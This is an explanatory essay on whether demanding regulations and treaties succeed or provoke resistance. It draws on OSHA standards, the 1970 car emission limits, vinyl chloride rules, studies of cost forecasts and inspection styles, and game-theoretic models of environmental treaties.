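OSHA's early history gives some support to the view that businesses oppose all regulation equally, so regulators gain nothing by asking for less. *Liberalism at Work* reports that between 1971 and 1976, when the agency generally accommodated employers, members of Congress introduced an average of 100 bills a year to limit it. None of the major amendments to OSHA's founding law passed.

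But some of the anger was about rules that were more petty than strict. As with the interlock, it had little to do with how much safety the rules provided. In its early days, OSHA turned more than 4,000 standards, many of them voluntary industry guidelines, into binding rules. Viscusi describes requirements for the exact thickness of handrails and the ridicule that followed a rule on portable toilets for cowboys. In 1978 the agency removed or changed more than 900 of these rules, which Viscusi thinks blunted some of the harsher criticism.

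Businesses sometimes ask for regulation, too. In the early 1980s, many states and cities passed their own rules on labelling dangerous chemicals. Bingham reports that industry then pressed the Reagan administration for a single national rule, and that this pressure overcame resistance from the White House budget office. Companies wanted the national rule because the alternative was a patchwork of local ones.

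The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode measured how firms' lobbying on the bill varied with what they stood to gain or lose, as Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*. They used a betting market to track the bill's chances and checked how each firm's share price moved with them. This showed which firms investors expected to win or lose, without relying on what the firms said.

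Firms spent more on lobbying the more they stood to gain or lose in value from the Waxman–Markey bill. The expected winners spent more in total, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the expected losers lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent.

These results suggest that strictness affects opposition, since firms have more reason to fight a bill if it threatens them with larger losses. However, a stricter bill may also promise its supporters larger gains, and emLab, the research group where Meng worked on the study, reports that extra lobbying had diminishing returns. Doubling firms' losses would therefore not necessarily do twice as much harm to a bill's chances of passing. The study covers a single bill and does not compare strict and mild versions of it. Because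 that bill never became law, the study is only indirect evidence about the repeal of existing requirements.

Meng and Rode's simulations suggest that giving more free permits to the firms most likely to lobby against the bill would have reduced opposition and improved its chances of passing, without changing the cap on total emissions. The government would have given up the money it could have raised by selling those permits.

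Regulators can also avoid a fight by requiring only what firms already do. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), describe how NHTSA did this after fierce resistance to its early technology-forcing rules. Its later standards mostly covered equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, and the industry accepted them without going to court. But many cars might have had the equipment without the standards, and Mashaw and Harfst conclude that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to more deaths.

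A rule that is likely to survive can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose a strict rule would save 1,000 lives a year and has a 40 percent chance of lasting, while a mild one would save 300 and has a 90 percent chance. The strict rule would save 400 lives a year on average and the mild one 270, even if the strict rule saves no lives once repealed. If the mild rule would save 500 lives, its average rises to 450 and it becomes the better choice, unless regulators could still adopt it after losing the strict one. California's board had that option because it could revise its own mandate, but OSHA could not easily adopt a milder rule once Congress had cancelled the ergonomics rule.

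## When have very demanding rules worked?

Before California's electric-car mandate, the US Congress tried the same approach on a larger scale. In 1970 it set limits on car exhaust that no car on sale could meet. Carmakers missed the deadlines, by eighteen years for one pollutant, but these limits are probably the best evidence that a very demanding rule can succeed.

### The car emission limits of 1970

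The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by about 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by about the same amount by 1976. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), it was not clear in 1970 how anyone would do this, and the Act left the choice of technology to the companies. Carmakers risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that didn't meet the limits.

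Carmakers said the deadline was impossible. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could halt car production after 1 January 1975.

There was reason to doubt the carmakers. In Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the law professor Ann Carlson says that an inventor named Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s. Carmakers did not adopt it. The government later accused them of conspiring for years to keep pollution controls off the market, and they settled the case.

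California's early rules had also given carmakers little reason to hurry. Miller and Solomon's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* describes how the state at first required devices only after they were proven, so a carmaker that perfected one would only have brought the requirement closer. After California approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, carmakers announced that they could fit their own a year earlier than they had previously said.

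A catalytic converter is a chamber in the exhaust system with a thin coating of metals such as platinum. On the hot metal, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead, which refiners then added to petrol, ruins the coating. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* explains that the EPA therefore introduced rules in 1974 requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. Nitrogen oxides are harder to remove because they have to lose oxygen, while the other two pollutants have to gain it. A "three-way" converter does both at once, but only if the engine burns air and fuel in an almost exact ratio. Engineers achieved this with a sensor that measures oxygen in the exhaust and a control unit that keeps correcting the mixture.

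The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them, a provision Vinsel calls a safety valve in *Establishing the State of the Art*. Five companies applied for a suspension, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, according to the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). The agency refused in 1972, but a federal appeals court sent the case back, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. In April 1973 the EPA gave carmakers the extra year and set interim limits for 1975 models. Congress and the agency then postponed the final limits several more times.

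| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | National limit in 1975 | Model year when the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 (1983 for some models) |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 to 1996 |

In 1977, the Clean Air Act might have looked like a failure. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reported that industries had not met its standards, deadlines had slipped and court disputes had severely hampered enforcement. Congress still kept the same basic approach, though it relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile.

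By then, however, carmakers had put converters on most new cars. The original limits required a 90 percent cut from 1970 levels, and the interim limits for 1975 still required cuts of 63 percent for hydrocarbons and 56 percent for carbon monoxide. A milder law requiring a 50 percent cut would have achieved less from the first year, even if carmakers had met it on time. For nitrogen oxides, the milder law would have been ahead for a year, because the national limit did not require a 50 percent cut until 1977. By 1981 it required a 75 percent cut.

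These figures come from tests on new cars, and cars on the road polluted more as their converters aged or their owners used leaded petrol. But these problems are far too small to explain away the long-run fall in pollution that Jacobsen and colleagues linked to the limits.

It is harder to tell whether carmakers were right about 1975. In EPA tests in late 1972, a small Honda with a new type of engine met the 1975 limits without a converter. Because the agency granted the delay, nobody had to do the same across a full range of large American cars. Politics contributed at least as much as engineering to the long wait for the nitrogen oxide limit, since a 1977 Volvo with a three-way converter tested below all three original limits in California.

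### Vinyl chloride in the workplace, 1974

The second success was faster. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of a very rare liver cancer. They had worked with vinyl chloride gas, which was then limited to 500 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April and a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, in October. By then an industry-sponsored study had found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm, so keeping the emergency limit might have left workers in serious danger.

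A government consultant concluded that engineering alone could not get vinyl chloride levels in PVC plants much below 10 to 15 ppm. *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, on the Cry Wolf Project's campaign website, which collects such forecasts, quotes an industry claim that a limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry".

Manufacturers sued and lost. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote in the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975) that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then vastly improved their plants within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in a few months. Clark also noted that workers at many plants still climbed inside the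 reactors to chip hardened plastic off the walls, although machines or high-pressure water could do the job.

OSHA gave the industry seven years to install the necessary equipment. Companies complied fully in about 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress. The most credible forecast had put the cost at around $1 billion, but a later survey of the companies put it between $228 million and $278 million.

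Most of the companies' changes were routine and expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating dangerous jobs. The surprise was a "stripping" process that was on the market within a year. It reduced workers' exposure and also gave manufacturers a better way to produce PVC.

The limit was strict, but employers could protect workers with respirators where engineering could not bring the gas down to 1 ppm. Clark relied heavily on this option in finding the rule feasible.

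### How often are costs lower than predicted?

The vinyl chloride forecast was unusually bad, but overestimates of cost are common. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared what agencies expected 25 rules to cost with later estimates of what firms had spent. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated the cost of two. Five forecasts were accurate, which generally meant within 25 percent, and the evidence on the other six was unclear. The published version (2000) covered 28 rules and found 14 overestimates and three underestimates. By 2011, ten surveys of such comparisons had each found overestimates in most cases, although some of the surveys included the same cases.

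A firm may spend little on a rule because it is not complying with it. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to meet a 1976 standard for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. The companies spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

Harrington and colleagues therefore also looked at the cost of each unit of pollution removed, and found that neither agency consistently overestimated or underestimated it. The EPA's forecasts were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. OSHA's were too high for three, too low for two and accurate for three. But agencies overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight rules in the sample that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, perhaps because firms could find cheaper methods that no regulator had thought of.

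The Office of Technology Assessment looked into why forecasts had gone wrong. The table shows the five health standards it examined and the industry it studied for each.

| OSHA standard | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Companies adapted more easily than expected |
| Cotton dust (1978) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Textile mills were replacing old machinery anyway |
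| Lead (1978) | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million | Smelters did not install most of the equipment |
| Ethylene oxide (1984) | $24 million a year | Slightly more | Many hospitals went further than the rule required |
| Formaldehyde (1987) | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to cleaner resins |

Cotton dust had given about 20 percent of textile workers a crippling lung disease, and the share fell to about 1 percent as mills met the standard.

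The lead standard went much worse. It cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air and gave the smelters that recycle old batteries five years to comply. OSHA was counting partly on a new kind of furnace, but the only American smelter that used it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead also collapsed, leaving smelters with little money to invest. In 1994 most of them still exceeded even the old limit.

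Even so, the lead standard doesn't appear to have backfired. Lead in workers' blood fell markedly because smelters introduced respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene, and EPA rules had reduced lead in the wider environment. A limit of 100 might have done better, since there was good evidence that most plants could reach it with existing methods. But smelters did not make full use of those methods, and OSHA's inspectors seem to have tolerated this, so a milder limit alone might have changed little.

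### What is a claim of infeasibility worth?

Most of these forecasts came from regulators. Companies have more reason to exaggerate costs, because a high estimate can help delay or weaken a rule. In 1994 the car industry estimated that California's low-emission standard would add $788 to the cost of each car, while the state's regulator predicted $114. The regulator later put the actual figure at $83, although such studies differ in which indirect costs they count.

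*Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, describes how an industry council produced a high cost estimate. When OSHA proposed a general policy on cancer-causing chemicals in 1977, the council based its estimate on seven substances it had picked from thousands of suspects to show the maximum burden. Under cross-examination, it admitted that other choices could have given other results.

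Companies can overestimate the cost of meeting a rule without lying. They have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never pass, so they quote the price of equipment already on sale. John German, a former EPA official, told the motoring publication Hagerty that carmakers were afraid to put new parts into production quickly because of the damage if something went wrong.

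An industry's cost forecast can also look worse in hindsight than it was. Harrington and colleagues point out that industry protests often delay a rule, and that firms may find cheaper methods during the delay. If the rule had taken effect on the original date, it might have cost nearly as much as industry predicted.

A regulator should therefore discount such claims heavily but still check them, ideally with people who have different interests. Honda's engine was better evidence about the 1975 limits than any statement from Detroit or the EPA. Equipment suppliers can also help, though they gain from strict rules and may be too optimistic. The lead smelters' case shows that not every complaint is a bluff.

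Forecasts of benefits also need checking. Resources for the Future, a research group, later reviewed another set of environmental rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, it found that regulators had overestimated benefits by at least a quarter in 10 of 22 cases and underestimated them in six.

### Conditions that favour demanding rules

Nobody has taken a random sample of very strict rules and counted how many worked. The known successes and failures differ in several ways, but the strength of the evidence that each difference matters varies widely.

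The best evidence suggests that demanding rules work better when regulators can measure compliance accurately. Better auditing in Gujarat reduced pollution without any change in the limits, while Europe's weak fuel test let carmakers report progress they had not made. OSHA's inspectors could sample the air in a PVC plant, and the EPA could test a car before it went on sale. Volkswagen later cheated on that kind of test, so regulators also need checks that firms cannot predict.

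There is also fairly good evidence that firms respond to penalties they expect to face. For instance, Chinese coal plants reported lower emissions while central inspectors were visiting. It is less clear how best to combine strict limits with enforcement. *In right balance, environmental regulations increased firms' profits, new study finds* (2016) describes a study of American chemical companies by Dietrich Earnhart and Dylan Rassier. Under light monitoring, strict limits were associated with higher profits than loose limits, but strict limits with frequent inspections reduced profits. This comparison of profits doesn't show whether the lightly monitored firms were inventing better methods or simply polluting more.

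A very large penalty may not be credible. At $10,000 a car, the fine in the 1970 Act could have shut down much of the industry, and carmakers knew that no government wanted that. The one-year suspension gave the EPA a realistic alternative. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the Act's limits with the government's first attempt to require air bags. From only these two cases, both in the car industry, they argue that how an agency carries out such a rule strongly affects whether the technology arrives.

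Slightly broader evidence suggests that demanding rules work better when regulators can see a technical way to comply. Catalytic converters already existed in crude form, and engineers knew where PVC plants leaked. California's regulators had no such assurance about batteries in 1990, nor did OSHA about the new lead furnace. Of the eight OSHA rules that the Office of Technology Assessment studied, seven proved technically feasible, as OSHA had judged, and the lead rule was doubtful. OSHA also rejected a cotton dust limit for yarn-making twice as strict as the one it adopted. Researchers who looked again a few years later found no new controls that would have made the stricter limit widely achievable. But eight rules is a small sample, and OSHA had chosen all of them with feasibility in mind.

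Demanding rules also seem to work better when they bind few firms. A handful of carmakers dominated the American market, and 21 companies ran all 37 of the country's PVC plants, while the ergonomics rule covered almost every industry. A regulator with a fixed budget can watch a few firms more closely, as Garvie and Keeler's model predicts, but no study here separates the effect of the number of firms from the other differences between these rules. Having few firms is also not enough, since the European car industry had few and almost all of them gamed the fuel test.

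Equal treatment matters because a firm may lose customers if it pays for safety and its competitors do not. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so regulation had to shape the market. Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, describes Myers as speaking for the industry in favour of the Clean Air Act, whose limits applied to imported cars as well as American ones. But a 1993 EPA rule on coke ovens did not bind foreign producers, and early anecdotal evidence suggested that it encouraged coke imports. Larger studies of firms moving abroad found modest effects.

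The last condition is that regulators can extend a deadline without giving up the goal. Vinyl chloride allows an unusually close comparison. OSHA, which could consider feasibility, limited the gas well before the EPA, whose law seemed not to allow this. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting firms choose their own methods and notes that many rules provide relief if costs turn out much higher than expected.

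Allowing extensions can also weaken a rule, because a company that expects a delay has less reason to invest. The EPA reduced this risk in 1973 by making carmakers argue their case in public hearings, granting only a one-year extension, and setting an interim limit strict enough that most new cars needed a catalytic converter. No systematic study compares limited extensions like this with open-ended ones, so the case for copying the EPA's approach rests on a few historical examples, the most persuasive being the 1970 emissions limits.

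## Does harsh enforcement make firms less cooperative?

Two inspectors can enforce the same rule differently. Suppose every workplace must have two fire exits. One inspector fines the owner of a one-room workshop that has a single wide door, while another decides that a similar workshop is safe enough and doesn't fine its owner. The rule is equally strict in both cases, but the owner who was fined may be much angrier.

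Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, explain that any general rule fits some sites badly, and inspectors who apply it literally everywhere turn an occasional nuisance into a constant one. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that the resentment this causes makes enforcement less effective, because managers who would have cooperated do only what the inspector can check. If they also stop volunteering information about hazards, a site could become more dangerous even as its recorded violations fall.

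*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes minimal compliance of this kind at an American nursing home. Inspectors had required goals in residents' care plans, so staff wrote easy ones, such as a resident smoking in their room only three days a week. Meanwhile, the home had rodent droppings and had kept no medication records for a month. But resentment may have played no part, since a home this neglectful might have written the same goals even for a friendly inspector.

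Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, quote the head of an American nursing-home trade association making a more direct claim, that owners who think a fine is unfair will take the money from food or medical supplies and blame the regulator. If this were common, fines could harm the residents they are meant to protect. But a trade association has an interest in making this claim, and an owner short of money might make the same cuts without resenting the fine. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, it is still an open question what size of fine improves care.

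### Persuade first, then escalate

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which pictures enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, inspectors explain the rule and try to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, they send a warning, then impose a fine, then prosecute, and finally suspend or revoke the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the inspectors become lenient again.

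A series of small steps can be more believable than a single drastic threat, such as the 1970 Clean Air Act's fine of $10,000 a car. Small steps can also work on firms that feel no resentment. In Harrington's model, a firm that cares only about money complies part of the time to regain the regulator's leniency. So evidence that responsive regulation works would not show that firms' feelings matter much.

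### The Australian nursing-home studies

The most detailed evidence on how firms react to inspectors comes from Australia. In 1987 the federal government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes, on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Teams of at least two inspectors visited each home and rated it on every standard. Because all the homes faced the same standards, researchers could study how the standards were enforced separately from how strict they were.

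In interviews for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai asked the heads of 410 nursing homes how likely the authorities were to detect and punish violations, and how much each punishment would hurt. Managers who expected likelier or more severe punishment generally did not run more compliant homes. Those who thought state governments were likely to detect violations did slightly better, but the correlation was only about 0.1, where 1 would be perfect. Expecting the federal government to detect violations made no measurable difference.

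This is weak evidence against deterrence, because managers of bad homes may have had good reason to expect punishment, which would hide any improvement in compliance that this expectation caused. Makkai and Braithwaite's *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), a follow-up that used repeated inspections, again found partial support for an effect of expected detection.

The 1996 study looked at whether unfair treatment made managers less willing to comply. Inspectors returned to 341 homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months. Managers said whether inspectors had been consistent and unbiased, had listened to them and had respected their rights. Those who saw the process as fairer were much more satisfied with it, but their homes' compliance did not improve significantly more. The main analysis covered only 192 homes, so it could have missed a modest effect.

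Homes improved more if their managers felt they had some say in the inspection, and if their inspectors reported using more praise. Homes whose inspectors scored 2.4 points higher on a ten-point praise scale, which was about the typical difference from the average, tended to meet about 1.5 more of the 31 standards.

Most managers in this study had little reason to feel mistreated. For instance, 84 percent agreed that inspectors had shown no personal bias against them, and 67 percent agreed that inspectors had always respected their rights. The study therefore provides little evidence about how managers would react if most of them considered inspectors unfair.

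*Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris, 2006) summarises another analysis of these inspections that better supports Bardach and Kagan. Compliance improved most under inspectors who disapproved of violations but believed in treating managers with respect. It improved less under permissive inspectors, and inspectors who disapproved without showing respect had the worst results. In these homes, disrespect appears to have done more harm than leniency. However, an inspector can impose a heavy fine respectfully, so these findings do not show that heavy fines have the same effect as disrespect.

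*Trust and Compliance* (1994) found that homes also improved more when their managers felt that inspectors trusted them. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes already at risk of providing poor care, so their trust may have partly reflected which homes were likely to improve anyway. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run randomised trials of different approaches.

### Danish farms and Israeli day-care centres

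Peter May and Søren Winter studied how inspectors enforced environmental rules on Danish farms. They measured how rigid the inspectors were with farmers and how readily they made threats. Carrigan and Harrington report that the inspectors did not fit neatly into strict, flexible and lenient types, and that flexible enforcement took more effort than other styles. An agency short of staff therefore can't assume that persuasion will save it work.

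That study described the inspectors' styles but not their results. Winter and May's separate survey of Danish farmers, published in 2001, found that a sense of duty and concern about others' opinions influenced compliance about as much as calculations of cost and punishment did. Knowing the rules also mattered. Farmers evidently had some goodwill that harsh inspection could destroy, but the survey does not show how easily that would happen.

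The best-known evidence that a penalty can destroy goodwill is an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, with no such rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine about three months later, late arrivals stayed at the higher level.

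One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Neither explanation requires parents to resent the fine.

The experiment applies only loosely to companies. It compared a small fine with no fine, while most regulated companies already face legal penalties. The parents dealt personally with the teachers they inconvenienced, whereas a factory manager may never meet the people who breathe the factory's smoke. A company that breaks the law repeatedly may also face larger fines or lose its licence, so it can't treat every fine as a price.

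The closest business parallel is a small fine for omitting a precaution that firms already take voluntarily. Some firms may decide that the fine is cheaper than the precaution, and they might not resume the precaution if the fine is repealed. To test this, researchers would need to measure what firms did before the fine was introduced, as Gneezy and Rustichini did with parents.

### Are most firms willing to comply?

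Persuasion makes most sense as a first step if most firms want to obey the rules. Regulators often cite a saying attributed to Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War: 20 percent of those subject to a rule will always comply, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will comply if they expect the authorities to catch the evaders. Bardach and Kagan repeated a version of it in their book.

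In *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese points out that Bowles had no systematic data. The percentages in Bowles's memoir are his impression of how individual drivers responded to a wartime ban on pleasure trips, not of how businesses responded to regulation. The memoir also puts the dishonest share at 2 or 3 percent, not 5. In an article for the Cato Institute, Coglianese adds that police could hardly tell a pleasure trip from a visit to a sick relative. Bowles concluded that governments should avoid laws they cannot enforce, and should rigidly enforce laws that most people support.

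Violations are also far more common than the saying suggests. A former head of enforcement at the EPA said that as many as 75 percent of major American water polluters violate their legal requirements each year, based on the firms' own reports. Many of these firms may be trying to comply, since even a brief lapse can count as a violation. But a regulator that punished only the worst 5 percent would leave most violators unpunished.

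Bowles's reasoning also requires people to notice when others get caught. When Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Kagan surveyed managers about a penalty case from their own industry and state, only about 40 percent had heard of it. Managers who knew more about such cases were no more likely to say they had improved their own compliance.

Other evidence suggests that firms do hear about penalties against other firms. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that an additional fine at one American pulp and paper mill cut the probability of violations across the state by 64 percent in the following year. Their study measured mills' behavior rather than managers' recollections. But a result from one closely monitored industry may not apply to industries with thousands of small firms.

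### What happens after inspections and fines

Most of the studies that Carrigan and Harrington review found that pollution and injuries fell after inspections and penalties. They would tend to rise if harsh enforcement usually made firms less cooperative. Wesley Magat and Viscusi estimated that each inspection of an American pulp and paper mill reduced the mill's average water pollution by 20 percent. A study in Quebec found a reduction of about 28 percent. At American workplaces, OSHA inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by 22 percent, although several older studies found little effect.

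Some of these improvements could be false, because firms report much of their own pollution and many of their own injuries. But pollution inspectors were checking the accuracy of the mills' reports, and the mills reported more regularly after inspections, so it is less likely that they were just hiding more pollution.

Canada's experience shows the risk of relying on persuasion alone. In the 1980s, Canadian regulators negotiated with pulp and paper mills and rarely punished them. Kathryn Harrison found that Canadian mills were 17 to 29 percent less compliant than American ones, and called the Canadian policy a "profound failure". Officials had spent much of their effort renegotiating deadlines and lowering standards. Differences in plant size and data quality may explain part of the gap. Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that their approach requires regulators to escalate, which Canadian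 officials seldom did.

But regulators may find it hard to escalate even when they have the power. Inspectors thought the American nursing home with the trivial care goals probably ought to close. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, they took only weak action because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a gruelling time and they did not want to repeat the experience.

Repeated warnings can also have little effect. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that 45 of the company Bupa's 72 Australian nursing homes had failed health and safety standards. The regulator had imposed sanctions on 13 homes and issued written warnings over months and years, but management reportedly did little in response.

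Friendly help seems to work best for firms that do not know how to comply. Sarah Stafford studied an EPA programme that offered American firms advice on hazardous waste. The regional programmes made violations less likely at sites that produced small amounts of waste, but not at those that produced large amounts. Larger sites may already have known how to comply, in which case advice would not have solved their problem.

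### How much does resentment matter?

Resentment seems to be a minor cause of backfire compared with the cost of complying and the chance of getting caught. Violations of American water-pollution rules are common, but resentment of harsh inspectors is unlikely to explain most of them. When Dietrich Earnhart and Robert Glicksman surveyed people at facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act, 96 percent called enforcement generally cooperative and fewer than 3 percent called it generally coercive.

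More direct evidence that cost matters comes from Wayne Gray and Mary Deily, who found that American steel plants were less likely to comply with air-pollution rules when complying would cost them more. Enforcement increased compliance at these plants.

Even enforcement that firms consider arbitrary can make them more careful. For *Regulatory Compliance When the Rule of Law is Weak*, Yee, Tang and Lo (2014) surveyed and interviewed managers of Hong Kong-owned factories in southern China. The factories adopted basic environmental measures to avoid punishment, and went further to protect themselves from unpredictable demands by officials. These are managers' own accounts, and the extra measures may not have been the most useful.

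Resentment probably matters most when safety depends on things inspectors cannot easily check, such as whether staff admit mistakes or follow a care plan when nobody is watching. In those cases, the nursing-home results are a good reason for inspectors to listen to managers and praise real improvements. Inspectors can do both while enforcing a strict rule, so the results do not justify weakening the standard or giving up fines.

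## Why do countries and companies refuse to join demanding agreements, or leave them?

Unlike a factory owner bound by national law, a country can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes, or sign and leave later, because no world government can stop it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore models treaties that last only if every member does better by staying than by leaving.

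### Barrett's ten countries

FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a worked example of Barrett's model. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. When any country cuts a unit of pollution, every country gains 10. A country's cost is one eighth of the square of its own cut, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because any further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains.

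Members of a treaty also count the benefits to one another, so they cut more as the treaty grows. Outsiders still cut 40.

| Members | Each member cuts | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten earn in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
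| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries join, each earns 20,000, but a country that left would earn 32,600. Its only penalty would be that the other nine would each cut 360 instead of 400. Countries keep leaving until three are left. Each of those three earns 4,600 and would earn the same if it left the other two, so none has a reason to leave. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The three-country treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the possible gain.

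The number three depends on the costs and benefits in the example, and other versions of the model produce treaties with anywhere from no members to every country. Countries that think further ahead can also sustain a larger treaty. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that five members may stay together if each expects its own departure to make another country leave. In Barrett's example, each of the five earns 7,000, while a country that left would end up outside a treaty of three and earn 6,200.

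### When asking for less achieves more

Harstad also shows how a modest treaty can achieve more than an ambitious one. Suppose the members count their own benefits in full but one another's at only two ninths of their value. With Barrett's numbers, Harstad's formula implies that all ten countries will join. Each cuts 120, the same as each member of the more ambitious treaty of three. The total cut rises from 640 to 1,200, and the ten countries together earn 102,000 instead of 57,200.

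But some countries may join regardless of the terms. Harstad mentions European Union members, which cannot easily leave a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. If six of Barrett's ten countries were committed in this way, the ambitious treaty would bring the ten countries 116,000 in total, more than the modest one. Negotiators therefore need to know how many more countries would join a softer treaty, and how many would join either way.

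Agreements can require more of some countries than of others. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) shows that for many problems, the trade-off between how many countries join and how much the agreement requires exists only if every member has to adopt the same policy.

Evidence from real treaties is mixed. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* examines more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce participation. Negotiators may therefore be able to insist on these provisions without losing members. Alternatively, countries may accept them most readily when a treaty requires little.

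### Why high compliance can mislead

Countries obey most of the treaties they join, usually without any threat of punishment. By the 1990s, some scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly mattered, and that most violations came from unclear wording or a lack of money and skill. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that countries mostly choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite losing most of its rehearsals, because it has switched to easier music.

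Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes countries act very differently from how they would have acted without it. By that standard, many famous treaties were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty, for instance, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

Treaties that demand more need stronger punishments for cheating. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each has to threaten to suspend the deal for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to end the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get larger.

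Some history fits this argument. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and several of its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by almost 3,000 tons. When countries agreed to lower trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a violator to block retaliation. But some arms treaties from around the end of the Cold War required large cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that these cuts were as deep as they look, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway.

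### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of only 37 countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that President George W. Bush opposed the treaty because he said it would seriously harm the American economy, and that he cited a 95–0 vote in the Senate. Senators had cast that vote in July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the treaty, so they were objecting to what it might demand rather than to costs anyone had already borne. They opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries.

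Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but found it expensive to comply and gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving. The protocol had no effective sanction to prevent this.

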